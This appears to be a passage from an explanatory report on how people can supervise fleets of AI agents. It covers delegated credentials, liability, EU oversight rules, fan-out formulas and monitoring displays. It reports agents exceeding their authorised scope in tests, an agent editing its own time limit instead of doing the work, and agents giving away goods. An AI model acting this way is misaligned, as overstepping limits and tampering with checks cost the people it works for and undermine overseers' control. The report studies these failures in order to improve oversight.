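Compliance is a separate problem. On 14 October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, not the directive, some of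 the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon enters service, so "don't know" would be an inadequate answer for any project that needed the senior review.

### Credentials, permissions and subagents

An AI agent's practical authority usually comes from a *credential*, a digital key that other software checks before it carries out a request. The credential's permissions determine which requests succeed. If the manager of the online shop lends her own login to an agent that is updating the search page, the agent can also change billing, because her login allows it. She would do better to give the agent a credential that works only for the search page.

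The same problem recurs whenever an agent creates a subagent to do part of its job. The subagent should get only the permissions that its task requires and its parent also holds. Suppose an orchestrator can read and edit the code of every service except billing, and can also publish new versions. A subagent that writes tests for the search page needs to read the search code and add test files, so it should get those two permissions but not permission to publish. If it turns out to need customer records that the orchestrator can't open, the request has to go to a person entitled to grant access.

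Permissions should therefore shrink, or at least not grow, as work passes down the chain, while prohibitions should pass down intact. Every subagent needs the ban on touching billing, however small its task, and a subagent's credential should expire no later than its parent's.

To trace an action back to a person, the records have to distinguish the agent from the person it acts for. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for letting programs act on someone's behalf, allows for this. With *impersonation*, the agent presents a credential that identifies only the manager, and the shop's records show her making the change herself. With *delegation*, the credential identifies both the manager and the agent acting for her, and it can list the earlier agents in the chain. The records could then show that the search agent changed a file on instructions from the orchestrator, which was acting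 for the manager. The service that receives the request should decide whether to allow it based on the manager and the current agent, and treat the earlier names only as a history.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent was technically authorised, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether its authority was validly granted. For example, a junior employee might give an agent a working credential to sign contracts that the employee has no right to sign. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, along with machine-readable legal terms that software checks as the agent acts. They are promoting their own design, and they list empirical validation among its open questions.

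Under Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September, software developers remain fully accountable for the security and functionality of anything they produce with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so that an investigator can tell which system produced a faulty line of code.

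Blycha and colleagues also ask what the chain of command is when an organisation's own agents act in conflict. In US Air Force training flights, any participant can call "knock it off" to halt the exercise, although only the flight leader directs it. A company could similarly let any affected employee pause an agent, but let only the person who gave the agent its order, or that person's superior, replace the order. If two managers of equal rank disagree, the disputed part of the work can wait until someone above them both decides. The records should identify whoever ordered a pause, so that nobody can obstruct a job anonymously.

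An agent should treat another agent's message as information, not as an instruction, unless it can confirm that the sender is acting for someone with authority over the task. A confident tone or a name like "manager" should not count as confirmation.

### How often agents exceed their scope

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in August 2026 that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 5 to 14 percent under the same conditions. The rate could be very different for agents with narrower permissions or tasks that offer less reason to break a rule, so the 8 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary office work.

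Even a much lower rate would matter to someone supervising a fleet. If each of 64 agents independently had a 1 percent chance of exceeding its scope during a job, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one did. At 8 percent, at least one almost certainly would. Agents that share a model and instructions probably don't fail independently, which would make trouble-free jobs more common but also make it more likely that many agents fail at once.

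Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision suggests that at least one developer considers the problem serious enough to hold back a product. It doesn't show how often the model exceeded its scope or how much harm it could have done.

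Agents can also cause losses while using powers their owners meant them to have. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office, with power to set prices. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. In a later version, a second AI agent acted as chief executive, and results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Limits on permissions would have prevented bad discounts only if they had included a minimum price, and the AI chief executive evidently did not make up for the first agent's poor judgement.

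### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for problems and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Article 14 mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The required oversight measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

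None of these duties applies yet. The EU has delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already covers. Even then, many agents won't be covered. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The shop's coding agents probably wouldn't be high-risk, but an agent that ranked its job applicants probably would. The Act also exempts systems that are exclusively for military use, so it doesn't apply to a jet built only for combat.

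It is unclear how well Article 14 suits a fleet. Gardhouse and colleagues consider its approach ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They argue that people can oversee an agent by setting its limits before it acts, which they consider arguably consistent with Article 14. This seems workable where someone can write down the important limits. But the Act also calls for people to monitor a system in use and override its output, and setting limits in advance does not by itself give a supervisor time to do either.

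### Whether a supervisor can answer for a fleet too fast to follow

People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. A supervisor may be able to do neither at the moment an agent acts. Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She loses most of the benefit of having an agent if she reviews every message, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, she may discover a breach of confidence after the damage is done. A fleet makes this worse, because 20 agents each handling 40 messages an hour would leave her 4.5 seconds for each message and no time for any other work.

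The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame for a system that other people designed. The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", but did not mention the people who built the software. Directive 3000.09 divides responsibility more fairly, because it also gives duties to the officials who test and approve a weapon.

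The argument for holding supervisors responsible begins earlier, with the decision to start the fleet. Blycha and colleagues argue that negligence law requires a defendant to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Everyone who deploys agents has had fair warning from published cases of agents taking unauthorised and irreversible actions. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the risk the deployer accepted, and the deployer cannot use it as a defence.

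In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent, which suggests that a supplier may have to answer as well as its customer. California is now testing how far developers' duties extend. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks by the company's agents and models, including one in July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. All three cases are against organisations and offer little guidance on what an individual supervisor should answer for.

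Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor set a *normative agenda* of rules, constraints, values and conditions under which the agent must consult her before the work starts. The research leader might let her agent decline routine meetings, forbid it to disclose unpublished results and require it to ask before replying to a journalist. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the agenda. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she is answerable for the outcome even if she did nothing wrong. Being answerable here means owing the people affected an explanation, which is less serious than deserving blame.

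When something goes wrong, there are four places to look for the failure. If an agent sends unpublished results to a journalist, the leader may never have written a rule against it (specification), the software may have encoded the rule wrongly (translation), the agent may have broken a correctly encoded rule (compliance), or the leader may have overlooked the same mistake in an earlier log (inspection). A missing rule or an overlooked log suggests that the leader is at fault, while the other two failures suggest that the developer is at least partly at fault.

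This proposal has difficulties, some of which Baum and colleagues discuss themselves. Two supervisors may take the same precautions, yet only one may have to answer for a disaster, purely through bad luck. Writing an agenda may also give a supervisor the illusion of control over an agent that doesn't reliably follow it. The UK test results and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggest this is a practical concern.

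Strict liability would go further by making whoever deploys a fleet pay for the harm it causes, without anyone having to prove fault. Victims would no longer have to find out which of 64 agents made the mistake and why. Blycha and colleagues say the law on this is unsettled, including for the person responsible for an orchestrator and the agents under it. They warn that companies would avoid using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Strict liability for the deployer could also let a negligent developer pay too little unless the deployer could recover some of the cost. The developer of the model, the company that builds the agent and the business that uses it each know different things about how it may fail. Gardhouse and colleagues find that requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately solve this problem of divided responsibility.

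Whether a supervisor can fairly be made to answer for a result depends heavily on what they were free to decide. A founder who chooses to run 64 agents at once can reasonably answer for that choice. An employee who has to watch those agents, but cannot slow them down, narrow their permissions or refuse the job, never had the opportunity for precaution on which Baum and colleagues base their argument. By the same reasoning, the manager who set up the job that way should answer for the result.

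## How many agents one person can supervise

A manager should have a basis for deciding how many agents one employee supervises. Robotics researchers have a formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. The formula has usually overestimated this number, for reasons that also apply to AI agents.

### Neglect time and interaction time

*Neglect time* (NT) is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back up to that level. Suppose an AI agent can work for 30 minutes before it needs its supervisor, who then spends 5 minutes checking its progress and redirecting it. While that agent works alone, she has time for six others at 5 minutes each, and she returns to the first just as it needs her again. She can therefore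 supervise seven agents:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 30/5 + 1 = 7

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses a slightly different quantity, *activity time* (AT), which is how long a robot makes progress after a command. Its formula is FO = AT/IT. Activity time is related to neglect time by AT = O × IT + NT, where O is the share of the interaction during which the robot keeps working. If the robot works throughout the interaction, O is 1 and the two formulas give the same answer. If it waits for instructions, O is 0 and the answer in the example is 6, because six agents are working while the seventh has the supervisor's attention.

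Cars and factory robots are at opposite extremes of neglect time, which is how long a machine can work without human attention. A driver has to steer almost constantly, so a car's neglect time is close to zero and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot does no work during a day of setup but may then run for months.

Olsen and Wood split interaction time into four parts: noticing which machine needs attention, remembering what it was doing, deciding what to do about the problem, and giving the command. They found that giving the command takes little of this time when there are several robots, so typing instructions faster would not help much. The first two parts tend to take longer as the number of machines grows. If running seven agents instead of three lengthens each interaction from 5 minutes to 7, the formula's result drops from seven agents to five.

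Another way to find the limit is to keep adding robots until the group stops doing better. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance levelled off at about eight simulated search robots for Olsen and Wood's users. It also reports that performance does not level off in some tasks with large swarms of simple robots, so eight is a result for one task and one interface. Performance can also level off because extra robots have nothing useful to do, even when the supervisor has attention to spare. For example, if one robot can already reach the only target, adding a second does not get a robot there any sooner.

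### The time machines spend waiting

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each machine the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding *wait time* (WT), which is how long a machine that needs help goes without it:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 5 minutes for its supervisor, the limit falls from seven to 30/(5 + 5) + 1 = 4.

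Some of the waiting is queueing, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. If two machines get stuck at the same time, one waits until the supervisor has finished with the other. The rest of the waiting happens because the supervisor has not noticed that a machine needs her, which Cummings and Mitchell attribute to a loss of situation awareness. A machine also waits while the supervisor thinks about its problem, but the formula already counts that as interaction time.

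Agents queue when the supervisor is busy, but an agent can also wait while she is free because she hasn't noticed its problem. In the example with four agents, each agent works for 30 minutes, waits for 5 and then takes 5 minutes of the supervisor's time, so she is busy for 20 minutes of every 40. A manager who saw her free half the time might give her more agents, but the actual problem is that she finds out too late which ones need her.

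### Leaving some capacity unused

With seven agents, as in the first example, the supervisor also has no time to rest or deal with anything unexpected, because seven 5-minute interactions fill the whole 35-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance got significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Seventy percent of the cycle is 24.5 minutes, which is enough for four agents (20 minutes) but not quite for five (25 minutes).

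This limit is also four, although in this case no agent waits. The two limits match because of the numbers in the example. A team should calculate both and use the lower one, because better alerts could eliminate the waiting but would not make it safe to keep someone busy for the whole shift.

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested what happens when each person runs fewer robots in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*. They asked 48 people to search simulated buildings for bombs, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. Half the sessions also had mines to clear. With only bombs to find, people working alone kept an average of 3.47 robots active, while people in pairs kept 2.19 each, 37 percent fewer. In the harder task with mines, people in pairs answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander and reported 36 percent less mental activity than people working alone.

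Whetten and colleagues' conclusion that performance did not decline is generous. In the harder task, people working alone found an average of 28 mines and pairs found about 30, so the second person added very little. The researchers explain that useful work ran short because there were few buildings to search and the remaining mines got harder to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a second supervisor relieves the first than that she adds enough output to justify her role. The relief could still justify a second supervisor where missing a problem has serious consequences.

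### Twelve people and four simulated aircraft

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction with a simulated attack on enemy air defences. Each participant supervised four identical drones, which started with targets and routes already planned. The participant changed the plans when threats appeared or targets moved, and answered questions from a simulated superior officer in a chat window.

The 12 participants were students, officer trainees and serving military personnel. Nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones professionally. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each had to pass a practice run with no more than two mistakes. They then did two 30-minute sessions in random order, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

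Three participants used each of four levels of automation:

- *Manual*: a table of times, targets and next actions.
- *Passive*: the same information as a coloured timeline for each drone.
- *Active*: the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them.
- *Superactive*: the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

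The last level is *management by exception*, in which the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. At the other three levels, the participant had to give the commands to arm and fire.

The software recorded how long the drones waited and why. Waiting time averaged 81.5 seconds while a participant worked on a drone's problem, 35 seconds while drones were in a queue, and 263.7 seconds while a participant had not noticed that a drone needed attention. In the unnoticed cases, the participant had typically forgotten to fire and left a drone circling, or had let one fly into a threat area. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

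Cummings and Mitchell then put the harder session's times into both formulas. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the level of automation. The 36 percent reduction was for the superactive level, where automatic firing gave participants less to do, but they still missed problems with the plan.

The suggestions at the active level were meant to reduce the load but seem to have backfired. Participants became preoccupied with removing busy periods from the schedule, although fixing one sometimes created another. In the harder session, they missed more problems and built up longer queues than the superactive group, and they could not effectively control even their four drones.

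Each level had only three participants, so one unusually forgetful person would make up a third of the group. Overall, the differences between levels in unnoticed waiting were not statistically significant (p = 0.144), although the number of replanning events clearly mattered. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the sample limits how far the results generalise. The capacities are also calculated, because every participant had exactly four drones and nobody tested how well anyone could manage three or six. The software recorded a problem as unnoticed when a participant was neither dealing with it nor doing anything else, but the participant could have been thinking.

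The more reliable result is therefore that a large share of the waiting went unnoticed, though even that needs checking for other tasks. A company cannot apply the 36 and 67 percent reductions directly to its own fleet.

### What the supervisor believes a machine can do

Neglect time, or how long a robot can be left alone, depends on the user as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood first measured it as a property of the machine by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed users redirecting robots early to keep them out of dead ends. Users also gave the robots short trips because they did not trust them to handle small problems.

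*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) divides neglect time in the fan-out model into how long the robot can work by itself and how long the supervisor estimates it can. The robot's actual ability sets the upper limit on fan-out. The less accurate the supervisor's estimate, the further the number of robots she manages falls below that limit.

Suppose again that an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. If the supervisor thinks it can work alone for only 10 minutes, she checks on it too early, and her limit is 10/5 + 1 = 3 agents instead of 7. If she thinks it can work alone for an hour, she leaves it stuck for half the hour. Each agent is useful for at most 35 of every 65 minutes, so seven agents do the work of about four. She is busy only 54 percent of the time and may believe everything is going well.

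To test the model, the researchers needed to know what people believed about their robots. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes simulated escape rooms built for such research, in which a player sends robots to collect keys and open locks. In the first version, the player estimates how long each robot will work alone, and a countdown timer shows the estimate. Because the player can't watch the robots continuously, researchers can tell when the player is attending to a robot and when the player has left it alone. The software counts how many robots are active each second.

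In the *Fan-Out Revisited* study, the new model predicted fan-out better than the two most widely used formulas, both of which overestimated it. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the advantage in a second setting with more uncertainty. But both papers used simulated escape rooms, where a robot's job is to carry a key across a map. In the first, a robot's useful time is the distance divided by its speed. An AI agent that is writing the wrong program also looks active, so a count of active agents would include it.

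The model is still helpful for deciding what to improve. If supervisors check too often, a better agent won't increase fan-out until they learn that it is better. If they check too rarely, a company could increase fan-out without changing the agent, by showing supervisors the agent's record on similar tasks.

Supervisors can also give one order to a whole group. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, extends the model to group orders and finds them necessary for large teams. However, group orders leave the supervisor with a less detailed view of each machine and less control over it. A high fan-out may therefore mean that a person is supervising a few groups and hardly supervising the individual machines in them.

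### One commander and a hundred robots

The CCAST commanders could direct so many robots at the 2021 exercise because they gave orders to groups. Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds over 12 shifts. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were above the overload threshold, though the researchers report the share as 3.2 percent. They conclude that one person can deploy 100 robots of different kinds on a realistic mission.

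Overload occurred unevenly, which the average doesn't show. On the day distinguished visitors came to watch, the plan was to launch all 91 physical vehicles at once and keep as many moving as possible. During the 35 minutes of observation, 16.2 percent of the estimates showed overload. Afterwards the figure was 4.7 percent, even though the commander then had 30 more simulated vehicles available and deployed 103 different vehicles, real and simulated. The pace of work seems to have mattered more than the number of vehicles.

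Much of the commander's workload came from finding out what the swarm was doing. It peaked when the commander was trying to tell which drones were still blocked over the launch area and whether returning drones had finished their jobs or been knocked out of the exercise. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

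The measurements have several weaknesses. Neural networks trained on a different supervision task estimated workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. The virtual-reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload the researchers used an average from a model of that other task. This is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. Stress also raised the estimate of physical effort when the commander was hardly moving, which may have exaggerated the overload. Rain moved several shifts to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were virtual.

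The two commanders were developers of the system, so they probably had an accurate idea of how long the robots could operate without help. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety problems, ran the dispatcher and revived drones that had been knocked out in the scenario. The ratio of one person to 100 robots therefore covers only giving orders, and keeping the swarm running took far more people per robot. The workload estimates also don't measure how long blocked vehicles waited for help, so the exercise doesn't provide a fan-out to compare with the formula's.

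### Fleets that change size

The number of drones or agents under supervision may change during a shift, because drones drop out when they fail or run low on power, and agents can start more agents. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7.

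The first study had 16 participants and swarms of 4 to 20 drones, which grew or shrank by two drones at a time or stayed the same size. Compared with when the size had not changed, participants tended to report the same or lower workload after an increase and the same or higher workload after a decrease. Another 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones that changed by 4 to 16 drones at a time. The effects on workload mostly remained for changes of 4 but disappeared for larger ones. With changes of 8, people were less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

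Hunt and colleagues suggest that people ease into a swarm that grows gradually, still feel the earlier strain after it shrinks a little, and mentally start again after a large change. A simpler possible explanation for the small changes is that people giving a rating every few seconds stay close to their previous answer, which would produce the same pattern without any lingering strain. The small changes also had little effect on accuracy.

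It seems reasonable for a supervisor to add a few agents at a time and to be careful about judging the load just after some have finished. The study doesn't show how many to add. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this kind of monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems, neither of which a seven-second clip tests.

### Civil rules on drones per pilot

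Under Part 107, the US rules for small commercial drones, a person may not act as the pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. A visual observer, who helps by watching the drone, is also limited to one. These limits apply however capable the drone is, which makes them easy to enforce but unrelated to any measurement of neglect time.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the limit, and light-show companies have used waivers to fly hundreds of drones under one pilot. The drones follow paths that software has already checked for collisions, in airspace closed to everyone else. The pilot mainly decides whether to start or stop the show, so neglect time is nearly as long as the show itself.

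Delivery drones fly separate routes over people who are not expecting them. The FAA has approved companies individually to have one pilot supervise several delivery drones, so the permitted ratio depends on each company's aircraft, software and procedures. In August 2025 it proposed general rules, called Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Under the proposal, a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of authorisation could have up to 100 drones active at once. That limit would apply to the company's whole fleet, and the proposal would not set one ratio of drones to supervisors for all operators. It would also place more of the responsibility on the company.

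A company using AI agents could also set the limit by type of job. It might allow one person to supervise 30 agents that check links on a website but only three that change the payment system. Like the test results for a play, approval of a limit should lapse when the agents' model or tools change substantially.

### Neglect time for an AI agent

All the quantities in the formula have counterparts in software. Interaction time includes writing the task, answering the agent's questions and checking its result. Neglect time ends when the agent gets stuck, finishes or begins doing something unacceptable. A company can get some of these times from its logs, but it may not learn until later when an agent first went wrong.

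Suppose an agent works alone for six hours on each task. The supervisor spends 15 minutes writing the task and 30 minutes checking the result. Half the tasks also need one intervention of 15 minutes, which averages 7.5 minutes per task. The total interaction time is 52.5 minutes, and the limit is:

FO = 360/52.5 + 1 ≈ 7.9

The supervisor can handle seven agents, or five if she is to be busy no more than 70 percent of the time. Eliminating interventions would raise the limit from seven to nine, while halving checking time would raise it to ten, even with the interventions. Developers may therefore gain more by making agents' work faster to check than by making agents ask fewer questions.

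The three ways of coping that Ma observed among developers affect different parts of this sum. More planning makes each task take longer to write but should let the agent work alone for longer. Reusable advice shortens the writing. Having other agents supervise can reduce the checking and may catch problems that the person would have missed, provided that the person doesn't then have to check the supervising agents just as carefully. An interface such as *ParallelPilot* might reduce waiting by showing which agent needs help. Tests of such an interface should measure the waiting, because the active display in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment kept people occupied with its suggestions while drones needed attention elsewhere.

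The effects of waiting also differ between aircraft and agents. A drone that waits in a queue uses up its battery. An agent that stops to ask a question can usually wait overnight with little harm, unless the job has a deadline or other agents depend on it. But an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working at full speed until someone notices, and the supervisor then has to deal with everything it did in the meantime. The formula gives a minute in the queue the same weight as a minute before a problem is noticed, so for agents it can overstate the harm from queues and greatly understate the harm from unnoticed problems.

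The supervisor's role also matters. Perkins and colleagues separate studies in which the person only helps machines that get stuck from those in which the person owns the goal and has to devise the strategy. A person who only helps can handle each problem separately, but someone responsible for the whole job must also check whether the agents' results fit together. The formula has no term for that work because it treats each machine as independent.

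### Why task length is not neglect time

AI developers often describe progress by the length of task a model can complete. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. The length is the time a skilled person would need. For several reasons, a supervisor can't leave a model with a 12-hour horizon alone for 12 hours.

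The 12 hours is how long the task takes a person. If the agent works ten times as fast, it finishes in 72 minutes, so using 12 hours as the neglect time would make the formula's answer about ten times too high.

A 50 percent success rate is also well below what most supervisors would accept. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at any point in its work, an assumption that the philosopher Toby Ord has proposed as a rough fit to results of this kind. If it has an even chance of getting through 12 hours of human work, the amount it can get through with a 95 percent chance of success is:

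12 hours × log(0.95)/log(0.5) ≈ 53 minutes

At ten times human speed, the agent would take a little over 5 minutes to do this. If each interaction took 5 minutes, the supervisor could manage two agents. If she insisted on a 99 percent chance of success, she would have to check on the agent about once a minute and would have no time for a second one.

This calculation assumes the supervisor must catch every failure immediately, which is often too strict. If a program can test the result and a failed attempt does no harm, she can let the agent finish and rerun any failed attempts. Her neglect time may be longer than the time horizon suggests. If the agent can send money or delete records, her neglect time may be much shorter. The same model can have very different neglect times for two jobs of the same length, because the acceptable level of performance depends on how much harm a mistake would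 do.

Test tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In a company, the requirements may change after an hour, or another team may alter the code the agent is working on. Even an agent that could complete its original task perfectly may therefore need its supervisor long before it finishes. And Olsen and Wood found, with much simpler robots, that people who don't trust a machine check on it sooner than they need to.

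OpenAI's own figures suggest that agents often need help to complete long tasks. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. The figure leaves out the tasks that failed. Calculating fan-out would also require knowing when each intervention came, how long it took and how long the agent had needed help before someone noticed.

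### Ratios at AI companies

Sumner's July 2026 account of the Bun rewrite describes about 50 workflows under one engineer, a ratio of about 50 to one. The ratio would be 4 to one if we counted working copies of the code, or 64 to one if we counted agents. The formula also requires the number running at the same time, and the 50 workflows may not all have run at once during the project.

A person who worked without a break and divided the time equally could give each of 64 agents 56 seconds of attention an hour. A person who was busy 70 percent of the time could give each one 39 seconds. That is hardly enough to remember what an agent was doing, so Sumner can't have been supervising them one at a time. He relied on the agents' reviews and the compiler for checking that the formula would otherwise count as his interaction time.

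The task was also unusually suitable because the old program showed what the new one should do and the work divided naturally into files. Sumner had created Bun, so he knew it as well as the CCAST commanders knew their swarm. The project is good evidence that someone with that expertise can direct dozens of agents on this kind of job. An employee who inherits 50 workflows in an unfamiliar program, with no older version to compare against, should expect a much lower limit.

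Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once. This indicates the scale of the problem but is not a fan-out, because it doesn't include the number of supervisors. The average would be 10 agents per person with 3,000 supervisors and 100 with 300. Even the correct average could mislead, since a few people might run thousands of agents through orchestrators while most ran two or three.

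A more informative report would give the number of people on duty, how many agents or groups each of them actually directed, how often they stepped in, and how long agents had been going wrong before anyone did. The last figure is the hardest to collect and, judging by Cummings and Mitchell's study of 12 participants, may matter most.

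## How supervisors learn what the agents are doing

How long a problem goes unnoticed depends on what the supervisor can see and whether she understands it. A drone's commander can read the aircraft's position and battery level from instruments, while someone supervising AI agents mostly gets text, much of it written by the agents.

### Situation awareness and how people lose it

Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A commander perceives that a drone's battery is at 30 percent by reading the number. She comprehends it if she realises that the flight home will use 25 percent, and she projects if she foresees that the drone will have to leave its building unwatched in about two minutes. A manager supervising an AI agent might notice a request for the customer database,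 realise that the agent's task doesn't require it, and foresee that the agent is about to copy private records. Each level depends on the one before, and a display that only lists facts leaves the supervisor to work out what they mean and what will happen next.

An overloaded supervisor loses awareness of the machines because they change faster than she can check them, so what she knows about each one dates from her last check. The CCAST commander's longest period of overload came during an attempt to work out how many vehicles were still active.

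Boredom also weakens a supervisor's awareness of what the agents are doing. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. A supervisor can face both boredom and overload in one shift if nothing happens for three hours and then five agents fail at once on jobs she has stopped following.

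### What aircraft and swarm displays show

Most drone displays are built around a map showing each aircraft's position, along with its current task, fuel or battery level, equipment health and data link status. A drone that has lost contact stays on the map at its last reported position, with its last reported battery level, and may look healthy. A good display therefore shows the age of each reading. It can also help the operator plan ahead by showing the minutes left before the drone must turn back, instead of a fuel or battery percentage.

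Nobody can read six values for each of 100 drones, so swarm displays use group summaries, which can hide a single failing drone. Suppose 39 drones in a group have 72 percent of their battery left and one has 5 percent. The group's average is about 70 percent, and a commander who sees only that figure has no reason to worry. Showing the lowest value beside the average would solve this problem.

When a drone hovers because others block its way, as happened near CCAST's launch zone, its battery, link and equipment may all be normal. CCAST's voice alert announced tactics that had failed, but a blocked drone that keeps looking for a route hasn't failed yet. Showing the time since the drone last made progress would reveal the problem, but a designer has to think of including it.

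### What an AI agent has instead of a fuel gauge

An agent leaves evidence of what it is doing, although it has no position in the ordinary sense. The important difference between kinds of evidence is whether someone can check them without relying on the agent.

| Evidence about an agent | Nearest aircraft equivalent | How to check it independently |
|---|---|---|
| Log of its actions | Recorded flight path | Compare it with the records of the services that received the requests |
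| Progress against the plan | Waypoints reached | Run tests that the agent cannot edit |
| Files and systems touched | Position | Compare files before and after, and read the access records |
| Spending | Fuel used | Read the supplier's usage meter |
| The agent's own report | A pilot's radio report | Check each claim against the other evidence |

An action log is fairly trustworthy if the software that runs the agent's commands records each command and its result. It is much less trustworthy if the language model writes its own description of what it did. Many interfaces mix the two, so a supervisor may not know which she is reading.

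Measuring progress is harder than displaying it. The interface in Zhou's OrchVis design shows progress for each goal and flags goals whose results conflict or are incomplete. The user can then open a panel with the goals above and the agents' workflows and tool calls below, along with the predicted risk and cost of possible repairs. This gives her detail only where she needs it, provided that the tests behind the progress display are right and the agents cannot change them. Passi and Singh cite Sakana AI's AI Scientist, an early research agent that, when its experiments exceeded a time limit, tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

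Spending can reveal an agent stuck in a loop, much as fuel use can reveal a leak. But Foster points out that existing computer systems do not connect a program's use of resources to the value of its goal. A meter can show that an agent has spent $40 but not whether the job was worth that much. It also gives no warning of damage that costs almost nothing to cause, such as deleting a database.

The list of systems an agent has accessed is probably the closest equivalent to an aircraft's position on a map. A company can make this list nearly complete for its own systems. When an agent uses the internet, the company can record its outgoing requests, but only the organisation receiving them can confirm what effect they had.

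### Whether people find the errors in a trace

A *trace* is the record that an agent's interface shows to its user. It usually contains the plan, the individual actions, summaries of those actions and some screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested how well people find errors in traces. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

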